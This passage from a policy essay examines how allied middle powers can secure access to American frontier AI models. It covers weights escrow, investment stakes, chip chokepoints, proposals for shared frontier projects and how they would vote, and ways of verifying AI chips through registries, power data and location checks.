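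A notice period protects against losing a model overnight. With 30 days' notice, an agency could finish urgent work, export its records and test a replacement. But governments waive notice in emergencies, and a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards looks like one. Notice also becomes less useful as attacks speed up. NATO's assistant secretary general Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe says the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, once years, could shrink to hours or minutes, according to UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China*.

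A list of exempt users would probably be more useful than notice of a restriction. Lutnick's letter of 26 June showed that the Commerce Department can restrict a model and still let named organisations use it, including their foreign staff. That list took two weeks to produce and contained only American organisations. Allied governments could ask Washington to approve a list of their cyber agencies and military headquarters in advance, so that these would keep access if an order cut off the general public.

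An ally can prevent a model from being switched off remotely by running it on its own machines. To do this, it needs the model's weights, the software that serves them, enough chips and people who can keep everything working. Who operates the data center matters more than where it is. Amazon, for example, will run Australia's top-secret cloud, and Washington could try to give Amazon orders.

Local copies of models become outdated quickly. At the current gap between American and Chinese models, if an ally stopped getting updates to the best American model, the newest Chinese model would match its copy within about seven months. Suppliers also dislike handing out copies because each one could be stolen.

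Escrow is meant to reduce that risk. Software buyers have long used it as protection against a supplier's bankruptcy. For AI, the developer would deposit encrypted weights with a trusted third party, which would release them to the ally if an agreed event occurred, such as 14 days without service. The ally would not hold a usable copy until then, so there would be fewer places to steal one from.

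It is hard to decide where the agent holding the weights should be based. The American government could order an agent in the United States not to release them. An agent in Switzerland would be harder to stop, but the developer might need an export licence to deposit the weights there. In either case, the developer would have to deposit each new version with the software to run it, and the ally would need idle or interruptible chips ready when the model was released. Only regular rehearsals would show whether the deposited model still worked.

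Investment stakes would give allies some influence over the companies that develop the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and an essay from the research group Forethought suggests that middle powers invest in such companies in return for guaranteed access. A large shareholder could object if a developer raised prices abroad or served American customers first when chips were short, but it could not make the company defy an export order. If a cut-off hurt the company, the ally would lose part of its investment as well as access to the model. Ordinary shares carry no right to use a product, so the ally's access to model updates would depend on the terms of the deal.

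Allies' strongest leverage against the United States comes from their control of chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Forethought argues that allies should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States denies them AI they need for their security. The threat is large but slow to carry out. The United States can cut off access to a model in an evening, while a Dutch refusal to ship lithography machines might take years to reduce the supply of chips. It would also hurt the Netherlands, which needs those chips too. Refusing to service existing machines would work faster but do more damage to other allies, especially Taiwan and South Korea.

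China may not be a reliable fallback either. Its commerce ministry has reportedly talked with technology companies about restricting exports of the country's best models.

Forethought even suggests giving allies "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access, though it expects this to become realistic only much later. The switches might deter a cut-off, but any ally holding one could cause a catastrophe by mistake, and they would be an excellent target for Chinese spies.

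An ally would have more time to respond to a chip embargo than to the loss of a model, because delivered chips usually keep working without the supplier's permission. The embargo would hurt gradually, as hardware ages and demand grows. But demand for advanced chips far exceeds what TSMC can make, so a useful guarantee would include a place in the queue as well as permission to buy.

### Managed dependence

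Hannah Merchant, a seasonal fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that Australia should negotiate better terms for its dependence on American AI instead of trying to escape it. She sets two goals in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026), a report published by the United States Studies Centre in Sydney: access to the same models that Americans have, and reliable computing inside Australia for sensitive work. She rejects a proposal to spend up to A$5 billion on government "AI factories", because the money would buy models well behind the frontier.

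She wants Australia to negotiate at three levels. An agreement with the American government would name access to frontier AI as a priority and exempt Australia from export controls on models. Agreements with developers would cover timely releases, use on classified systems and fair treatment of Australian customers. Cloud companies would get good conditions for building data centres in return for commitments on capacity, continuity and price.

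Merchant also warns against tying access to other negotiations. Britain's technology agreement with the United States depended on progress in unrelated trade talks, which let Washington suspend it as a punishment.

Australia's bargaining position is weaker than its close alliance with the United States suggests. Merchant looks for assets that are essential, hard to replace and scarce. Among critical minerals, she finds that only neodymium and praseodymium, used in magnets, currently qualify, though more investment could add gallium. Ordinary data centres do not qualify, because American cloud companies have disclosed larger plans elsewhere, worth about $36 billion in India and $18 billion in Japan, compared with $16.5 billion in Australia. She thinks Australia could stand out by hosting the training of frontier models, which requires much more trust than running them for customers. Australia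 already hosts Pine Gap, a very sensitive American intelligence base.

She wants Australia to become so useful that the United States would harm itself by cutting it off. She argues that if a close ally threatened to withhold any of these assets, it would destroy the trust that makes them valuable.

The calculation above raises a problem for Merchant's argument. If Washington is certain that Australia would never restrict a data centre, p is zero and hosting adds nothing to C through retaliation. Merchant could reply that a cut-off would have costs even without a threat, because Australian voters might turn against new data centres or officials might take longer to approve them. That is plausible, and the example needs only a one-in-six chance of restrictions. But she also recommends advertising Australia as a host that won't use its power over data centres against American interests, which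 would push that chance towards zero.

A country that hosts a foreign company's data center has the most power over the company after construction, when the company has spent its money and can't move the building. The host has less power over the company's government, and that power fades if the data center isn't kept up to date. Australia would do best to write its access terms into the original permits and renew them whenever the owner wants more electricity or land.

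### Four routes for middle powers

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published before the June order, sets out four broader strategies:

- **Specialise:** become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with lithography. This takes heavy investment and a good guess about what AI will need, and a foreign buyer can take the prize. Google bought Britain's DeepMind in 2014.
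- **Align:** commit to one superpower in exchange for preferential access. The United Arab Emirates has done this with the United States, using its money and energy to get good terms. It is fast, but the junior partner suffers if the superpower's priorities change.
- **Share:** pool money and bargain as a group, as the EU does. Members are harder to pick off one at a time, but they have to agree with one another, and Chatham House does not expect the EU to lead at the frontier.
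- **Hedge:** combine several foreign suppliers with domestic systems for the most sensitive work, as Japan does. This requires skilled staff, costs more to run and can make every supplier suspicious.

The events of June most weakened the case for aligning. Australian agencies lost access to Mythos even though Australia is about as closely aligned with the United States as a country can be. Chatham House advises countries that align to get the terms in writing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend them, but Australia had no such terms for frontier models.

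Hedging worked better, because OpenAI's models gave the EU something to use while it waited for Anthropic's. How well a backup deters a cut-off depends on why the supplier would withhold access. If Washington wanted to pressure an ally, a good backup would reduce B, because the ally would suffer less and have less reason to give in. If Washington feared a model would leak, the backup would leave B unchanged and would only give the ally something else to run.

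Specialising and sharing both raise C, but they take years. A small ally that wants protection sooner could start with a place on an approved list of users, a second supplier and a local model for its most urgent work. These measures would not match the newest American system, but building a rival would cost far more than most allies can afford alone.

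## Shared frontier AI projects: who pays and who decides

Allies that can't afford a frontier model alone could build one together. They would have to agree where to host it, who may use it and who can switch it off. The main proposals differ mostly in whether the United States leads the project, is the majority shareholder or takes no part.

### Three designs

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies pay jointly for a very large computing cluster (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). They would train one frontier model on it as a pilot and build a bigger cluster if the pilot went well. Private and national projects could merge into the partnership later.

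Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States developed the aircraft with allies grouped into three tiers. Partners that paid more got more of the technology, a better chance at contracts and earlier access. Even a partner that paid could lose its place, however. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey had helped to pay for the aircraft and made parts of it.

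Members of Belfield's partnership could send requests to a central model, or licensed bodies in each country could hold the weights and adapt them under supervision. He compares this to an enrichment plant that ships fuel to nuclear power stations. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty of safeguarding weights, because an inspector can count fuel rods to check that none are missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place.

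*The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), written just after Washington's June order cut off Fable 5, describes a shared project without the United States. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since each might prefer its own deal with Washington, but they could join later at a higher price. A single company, run like an American AI developer and spread over several cities, would do the work. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company and keep other officials from interfering.

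The third design is modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964. Members invested in the system and paid for what they used, and they received a return on their capital and free access to the technical data. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the network reached every continent by 1969.

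Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a draft treaty based on this history. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The members would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would train frontier models outside the project only with its approval.

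| | US-led partnership (Belfield) | Middle-power project (Leicht) | "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU states, with leading companies | EU, Canada and Australia at first | Five Eyes, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea; others can buy in |
| Site | United States | Several member countries | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
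| Security | Run by American agencies | Run with members' security authorities | Strict common rules, with kill switches for the founders |
| Funding | Governments and companies, in tiers | About $500 billion over four years, mostly from treasuries | Shares, of which the United States holds 52% |
| Weights | Held centrally, perhaps with licensed copies | Held by the company; no rule on members' copies | Encrypted and split among the founders |
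| Rights of use | United States first, then allies | Members first; outside funders one rung below | Members by agreement; cooperative non-members get cheap, restricted access |

### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht calls his figure a rough approximation, but he does itemise it.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
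| Payments to keep voters and industries on side, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned computing until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help write the code | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

The staff budget includes hundreds of millions of dollars for each of about seven founders, because people of that standing already own large stakes in American companies. Leicht openly describes the $80 billion for voters as effectively a package of bribes.

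Spread evenly, the project would cost $125 billion a year. The six members of the G7 other than the United States have a combined GDP of roughly $22.5 trillion, so their burden would be:

$125 billion / $22,500 billion = 0.56%

That is affordable in principle, since NATO's European members and Canada raised their core defence investment by more than this in 2025 alone. But the six include Britain and Japan, which Leicht expects to stay out. Without them, Germany, France, Italy and Canada would have to pay about 0.9 percent of their GDP. If the rest of the EU and Australia joined and paid their full share, the figure would fall back to just under 0.5 percent, but burden-sharing theory gives some reason to doubt that small members would pay theirs.

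A year of Leicht's project would cost less than two months of capital investment by the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In January they expected to invest at least $640 billion during the year. By October their forecasts totaled $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026).

Leicht thinks this comparison is misleading, because the American companies need most of their data centres to serve customers and his project would have few customers at first. He is right about the early years, but the difference would shrink once member governments and firms started to use the model. He also expects a frontier model to stay at the frontier for only about three months, so the members would have to keep paying after the fourth year unless the company had found a great many customers by then.

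Chips would be the hardest thing to buy, since Washington could block their export. Leicht would have the members respond by threatening to withhold Dutch lithography machines, partly so that Nvidia would lobby the US government on the project's behalf. The threat would be stronger if the countries he expects to decline joined. South Korea, for example, makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which the members could then also threaten to withhold.

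European governments have started a much smaller project. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It is to receive a little over €1 billion, including €800 million from companies over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million hours of processor time a year, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. That equals about 11,400 processors running continuously. Leicht's project would have roughly 260 times as many.

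The European laboratory will be a non-profit company owned by a consortium of states, and its managers will choose the projects. It will research areas such as models of the physical world, where the commercial payoff is too distant for most investors. The founders haven't decided who may use the resulting models or their weights. Leicht considers this research a reasonable long shot but no substitute for a frontier model, because a developer with far more compute would probably find any new method first.

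Leicht also rejects the idea of paying less for a model that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington withholds the best models, a second-best one is little help, and if it doesn't, allies can import them. This overlooks what happened in June, when Washington withheld two models for less than three weeks. A somewhat weaker substitute would have been very useful to an Australian agency during that time. Leicht's argument holds for a long and complete cut-off, which is the case his project is meant for.

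He does not expect governments to pay for it. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but warns that it could become an argument for doing nothing.

### Cooperating on deployment

A cheaper approach is to cooperate on using AI. Four months before the June order, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in integrating frontier AI into their governments and economies. In June, Leicht still thought that combining this with access deals was their best option.

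The most specific plan is for Britain and Canada. In RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern propose a partnership with five parts:

- a jointly funded accelerator for defence AI, limited to systems that forces can actually deploy
- shared purchasing, standards and verification
- joint testing, building on Britain's AI Security Institute
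- military test sites and war games
- exchanges of skilled staff, with a special visa and better public-sector pay

They argue that a model near the frontier is good enough for most purposes, from shipbuilding to health care, if people use it widely. Their plan also avoids most disputes over control, because each government would decide what its own forces deploy, and either could leave without having to divide a shared frontier model.

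Canada and the EU already cooperate on some AI projects. In October 2026 Canada joined the EU's shared supercomputer programme, which lets Canadian researchers and companies apply for time on machines such as Germany's JUPITER (BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Ottawa also promised up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, a Canadian developer that is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha (Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*).

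Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends concentrating such money on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than price. It warns that scattered national projects with budgets in the low billions are unlikely to change much.

A fall in AI investment would help this strategy. Bego (2026) argues in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that a market correction could turn attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones, which smaller countries can afford to adapt. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, but by the end of October the four big American companies had barely changed their spending plans, and Microsoft's small cut was due to late deliveries.

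Deploying a model still leaves a government dependent on its supplier, and better purchasing rules would not get a Canadian cyber-defence team the newest model. The two approaches therefore address different concerns, and for most government work, the cheaper one meets more of the need.

### Four separate decisions

Allies that share a model face at least four decisions: whether to train it, release it, use it in war and stop it. These decisions need different rules because they differ in how much time allies have to make them and whether anyone can undo the result.

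Engineers plan a large training run months ahead, so members have time to examine the risks and vote. Releasing a model's weights needs more care, because nobody can recall them once they are published. A commander in war may have only minutes to decide, too little time for nine governments to vote. An emergency stop is just as urgent, but a member that could order one alone could also threaten to do so to win concessions on other issues.

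| Decision | US-led partnership | Middle-power project | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | United States, after consulting | The company, within its budget | Simple majority, which the United States has |
| Release | United States, after consulting | No rule | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Use in war | No separate rule | No rule | No separate rule |
| Stop | United States; others can withdraw | No rule; members that leave early lose their investment | Simple majority, or a founder's kill switch |

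Belfield considers consensus and several kinds of voting but expects the United States to reject them all, because each could lead to gridlock or leave it outvoted. Allies would still have a voice and could leave, so their influence would depend on how much the project still needed them. A country that contributed mainly money would lose most of its leverage once the computing cluster was built.

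In the same paper, Belfield describes a stronger control, in which the chips for a training run start only after every party approves the job with its own cryptographic key. This would give each member a veto over training, but no control over models the members had already trained.

Forethought wants to protect the weights in a similar way, if the technology allows. The project would encrypt them and give each of the nine founders a part, so that unlocking them required six. The standard cryptographic method for this is called secret sharing. To let any two people recover a secret number, one can draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and give each person a different point on the line. Two people can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one person can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A threshold of six requires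 a curve that takes six points to determine.

The founders would have to settle two problems with splitting the key. First, six of the eight other founders could unlock the weights without the United States, which would surely demand that its own part of the key always be required. Second, split keys protect stored weights well, but a model has to be decrypted inside the chips to run. Once it is running in an American data centre, the other members have to trust the hardware and whoever guards the building.

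The kill switches have a different weakness. Forethought says the leaders of all founding members would have access to them. If one leader could act alone, New Zealand could halt the whole project, but if several had to agree, the United States might have time to disconnect the switches first.

### Consultation without control of use

NATO has dealt with a similar question about who decides in wartime since the 1960s. The United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe to defend allies who had little say over them. Washington first proposed a shared fleet of 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews of mixed nationality. The allies would have helped to pay, and the United States would have kept a veto over firing. West Germany was interested, but Britain was unenthusiastic and France was hostile, and the plan failed.

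In 1966 the allies settled for a committee, the Nuclear Planning Group. Every NATO member except France takes part, whether or not it has or hosts nuclear weapons. Defence ministers discuss where the weapons are, how safe they are, what they are for and when the alliance might use them, and the group decides by consensus.

American nuclear bombs stored in Europe remain in American custody, but in a war some allies' pilots would carry them in their own aircraft. NATO's stated procedure requires political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, followed by authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. A host country can keep its aircraft on the ground, but no ally can order a strike with an American bomb or prevent the United States from launching its own missiles from its own territory.

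An equivalent group for AI could see a shared model's test results and incident records, agree on which military uses are acceptable, and rehearse a crisis every year. The state holding the weights would keep control, and every member could refuse to let its own forces use the model for a particular task. This would benefit an ally that now learns of changes to the model from a company's website. It also suits Belfield's partnership, in which allies are unlikely to get more than consultation.

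The nuclear precedent is weaker on speed and frequency. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so ministers can treat each possible use as an exceptional event. A military AI model may handle thousands of requests a day, so ministers could approve types of use, such as planning air defence, but not each request. Even NATO's nuclear guidelines promised consultation only if time and circumstances allowed.

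A stronger written right may not last. In 1943 Britain and the United States secretly agreed that neither would use an atomic bomb against anyone without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members knew nothing of the agreement, barred sharing atomic secrets, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right. An ally that wants a say over the military use of a shared model would do better with a treaty that the US Senate has approved.

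Intelsat offers little guidance here. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, so its members rarely had to decide on anything like an attack.

### Why votes differ from power

Members can at least vote on training and release. But a country's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its influence, because votes matter only when they change the result.

In 1965, the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a way to measure each member's voting power. The method starts with every group of members that has enough votes to win. A member is critical to a group if the group would lose without it. A member's voting power is the number of groups to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

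Suppose four countries, A, B, C and D, have 50, 20, 20 and 10 votes. If a decision needs 51, A wins with any partner and the others cannot win without A. There are seven winning groups, and A is critical to all of them. B is critical only to the group AB, C only to AC and D only to AD. The total number of times a country is critical is therefore 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10.

If a decision needs 66 votes, A and D together have only 60 and lose. Six winning groups remain: AB, AC, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD. A is critical to all six, B to AB and ABD, C to AC and ACD, and D to none.

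| Country | Votes | Power if 51 votes are needed | Power if 66 votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70% | 60% |
| B | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| C | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| D | 10 | 10% | 0% |

The higher threshold protects B and C against A, but it leaves D paying a tenth of the bill with no influence. Luxembourg was in a similar position in the Council of the European Economic Community in 1958. It had one vote out of 17, and proposals from the Commission needed 12 to pass. The other members each had two or four votes, so any combination of their votes was even and Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result.

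Intelsat's founders carefully chose voting thresholds under which the United States needed some European support for the most important decisions. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but these decisions needed a further 12.5 percent from other members, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent. If members did not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 percent.

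If the Europeans count as one voter and Canada, Australia and Japan as another, the power index under the first rule is 50 percent each for the United States and Europe and zero for the other three countries. After 60 days, it is 60 percent for the United States, 20 percent for Europe and 20 percent for the other three together. The Europeans could delay a launch, but they couldn't block it permanently if the other three sided with the United States. The index ignores bargaining, and in practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

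Forethought's plan for AGI would give the United States 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries that follow the rules, and outside investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone because it would hold a majority. For major decisions, if each of the four groups voted as a bloc and all shares carried votes, a two-thirds rule by itself would give the United States 60 percent of the power, the other founders as a group 20 percent, the investors 20 percent, and the rule-following countries none.

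But major decisions also need the approval of two-thirds of the founders. Under this rule, the United States has half the voting power, the other founders together have the other half, and everyone else has none. A country such as Italy or India could buy a large stake without its vote ever changing the outcome.

The draft also has a gap. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only the shares that carry votes, the American share would be:

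52 / 77 = 67.5%

The United States would then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and the only remaining check would be the count of founders. A treaty could prevent this by capping American votes. Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40 percent of the votes.

### Slowness and leaks

The F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns, which makes it an awkward model for a project that needs to move quickly, as Belfield acknowledges. Intelsat moved faster, launching its first satellite in 1965, a year after its founding. But much of that speed came from the head start of one American company, COMSAT, which had ordered the satellite before the founding agreement existed.

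Intelsat's procedures are its more useful lesson, and a shared AI project could copy two of them. First, a small group quickly signed an interim agreement on terms that favoured the United States, and promised to renegotiate. Second, members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies' price and quality were competitive. Interim terms would be riskier for allies in an AI project, however. Satellite technology spread during the 1960s and 1970s, which helped the allies when they bargained again. If AI lets the United States pull further ahead, Washington may have much less reason to reopen the agreement than it had in 1969.

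Adding members also increases the number of people who could steal the weights. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, joined the Manhattan Project as part of the British team. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with allies, and that a government-backed project would be more secure than a company. When he wrote in 2024, no AI developer met the level of security that RAND thought necessary to stop criminal gangs. That level is two below the one needed to stop the most capable states. The stricter levels involve windowless rooms, intrusive vetting and limits on travel, which many researchers would refuse.

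Leicht's project, by contrast, depends on leaks. It would hire staff from American laboratories, which he calls "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". Developers have always caught up with one another this way, but the US government would probably see the whole project as a leak.

### Concentration of power

If all frontier training moved into one project, whoever controlled it would have no competitor. Forethought accepts this risk because a monopoly could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. Forethought would rely on the other members to stop any one government from taking over, and argues that a group of democracies is less likely to support a dictatorship than a single democracy is.

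How widely a shared project spreads power depends on the rights its members can actually exercise. In Belfield's partnership, the allies are consulted but do not decide, so their main safeguard is that a secret would be harder to keep. In Forethought's proposal, the founding members could veto the model's release and changes to its basic instructions, but the United States would control day-to-day decisions and host half the computers. Leicht's project would leave the American companies as rivals. It would spread power more widely but add another competitor to the race between blocs.

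Belfield scored private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranked the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoidance of hostile competition, second for security, and last for feasibility.

### A leading state that would rather act alone

Whether a shared project is feasible depends mainly on the United States. Belfield argues that Washington needs allies to share the cost and to provide chips, energy and talent. The argument about cost has weakened since he wrote. He thought companies might be unable to afford clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but four companies together are now spending more than $700 billion in a year. The argument about inputs was always incomplete, because American companies can buy Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips without giving either government a vote.

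Cost could again become a stronger argument for shared projects. Several of the largest investors in AI now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. If lenders and shareholders lost patience, Washington might look for partners to keep construction going.

One encouraging part of Intelsat's history is that the United States chose a joint system without much pressure, even though it had the technology and money to build the satellites alone. It wanted to impress developing countries during its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and it needed foreign consent for the ground stations. The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they couldn't, and negotiated the best terms available.

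Allies today have more bargaining power in one respect, since they control steps in the chip supply chain that American companies would need years to replace. Forethought suggests that they form a coalition before approaching Washington and offer it secure chip supplies in return for votes. They would need to agree on what to withhold if Washington refused. The seven governments behind the European laboratory are still considering how much computing time to give it, so they are some way from such an agreement. But a common position on chips would cost them much less than $500 billion.

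## Checking that members keep to the terms

Allies that pool chips, guarantee one another access or train a model together will each want to know that the others are doing what they agreed. Verification is the means of finding out. An alliance based on compute would have to verify five things:

- where the chips are
- who uses them
- whether large training runs match what members declared
- whether data centres meet the agreed security standards
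- whether members receive the access that others promised them

Checking that members provide access mostly means checking the United States, because it supplies the best models. But nearly all the methods now in use or before Congress let American officials and companies see what foreign buyers do with American chips.

| Method, from least to most intrusive | What it can show | What it can't show | Status in December 2026 |
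|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Whether the chip is really there | Proposed |
| Data-centre declarations | What the owner says about its chips and customers | Whether the owner is telling the truth | Required for some American exports |
| Satellite images and power data | The size of a site and roughly how much it could compute | Who uses it, and for what | Researchers already do this |
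| Location reports from chips | That a chip is within some distance of a known server | What the chip is doing | Nvidia requires them from some foreign customers; a US bill would go further |
| On-site inspection | That the chips and security measures are in place | What happens after the inspectors leave | American export checks only |
| Reports from the hardware on its own use | How hard a chip is working and whether someone has altered it | The purpose of the work | Monitoring software is on sale; remote control is only proposed |

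### Registries and declarations

Belfield would start with a registry that gives every advanced AI chip a unique number and records each change of owner until the chip is destroyed. He thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. If a chip disappeared, the last registered holder would be responsible for it, so sellers would have a reason to vet their buyers carefully.

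The registry has to start at the factory, because otherwise a member could leave some chips off it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the key chip producers register their facilities with a central verifier. The verifier could then compare the number of chips that left the factories with the number in data centres, in transit and scrapped. Chips sold before the registry began would leave a gap in it for several years, until they were too old to matter much.

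Declarations add information about users. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends that exporters use software to search corporate filings for a buyer's hidden owners, and compare the buyer's stated use for the chips with its actual business. These checks can stop a sale to a front company but do not show what a customer does afterwards.

Chinese companies can rent chips as well as smuggle them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that chips rented abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. It also warns that the American rule of November 2026 does not cover data centres inside the United States, so the rentals could move from Malaysia to the suburbs of Washington. An alliance would want American data centres to declare their customers on the same form as data centres elsewhere.

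### How many chips to check

A registry is only a list until someone compares it with the chips. Fortunately, inspectors don't need to look at all of them. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check n chips at random, the probability of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the chips in a registry are missing, 300 random checks will find at least one missing chip with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The same number of checks works about as well for a registry of ten million chips as for one of a hundred thousand.

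The calculation covers only declared chips. It assumes that inspectors draw their sample from the whole registry, that members can't predict the sample or move chips to fill the gaps, and that inspectors always recognise a missing chip. The result changes a great deal if some of these assumptions are wrong.

| Missing chips | Checks | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, spread across all sites | 300 at random | 95% |
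| 1%, spread across all sites | 300 at random, each spotting a gap 80% of the time | 91% |
| 0.1%, spread across all sites | 300 at random | 26% |
| 0.1%, spread across all sites | 3,000 at random | 95% |
| 1%, all from one of 50 equal sites | 100 at each of three random sites | 6% |

The plan in the last row, visiting three sites and checking a hundred chips at each, will probably miss the site with the problem. An inspectorate with a small travel budget may be tempted by it because it is much cheaper than visiting fifty sites.

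One missing chip does not prove cheating, because chips fail and a technician may forget to record a replacement. It should lead to questions and a larger sample.

Random checks would fall mostly on the United States, which has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute and would have an even larger share of an alliance without China. More than 200 of the 300 checks would probably be there. The US government has never offered foreign inspectors this kind of access to its data centres.

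### Evidence from outside the fence

Members can collect satellite images and power data without anyone's permission. Belfield notes that the first major nuclear arms agreements of the Cold War relied on methods like these because the Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its territory. Power gives only a rough measure of a data centre's compute. China's Horinger site has about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, but a site with more efficient chips would get more computing from the same supply.

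Power data is more useful alongside a declaration. Suppose a member declares one training run of 10^26 calculations at a site with 100,000 H100s, and each chip manages about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. The run should take:

10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If the site drew full power for 90 days, the member has about two months to explain. The explanation may be innocent, since serving customers also uses a lot of power. Belfield describes how an auditor could narrow down the possibilities by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which protects secrets but means the member still has to explain why a chip is busy.

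A finished model can also contain evidence of the chips used to make it. Before training, developers fill a model with pseudorandom numbers, and their pattern depends partly on the type of chip that generates them. According to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, the researcher Will Depue found that traces of this pattern can survive training. His method correctly identified the type of chip for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It also found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies.

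The method identifies the type of chip that generated the starting numbers, but not where that chip was or whether the developer had rented it legally. It also requires the model's weights, which most leading American developers keep secret.

### Location reports from chips

Modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most developed method of checking their location: a server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

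A fast reply therefore rules out a distant location, but a slow one proves little because the network may be congested. Avellar adds that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many chips go missing. It also depends on the keys inside the chip staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead, and achieved up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

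IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated in 2024 that a software system for verifying chip locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, so cost should not be an obstacle.

Congress is close to requiring something of this kind. On 3 December 2026 the Chip Security Act got the last approval it needed to go into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act, which is not yet law, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that go abroad. Exporters might be able to comply with on-site audits or legal attestations instead of trackers, according to CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). An attestation is much weaker evidence than a timed signal, so how well the act would verify where chips are depends heavily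 on which of these the department accepts.

The chip industry's trade association had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). He said they never put this in writing.

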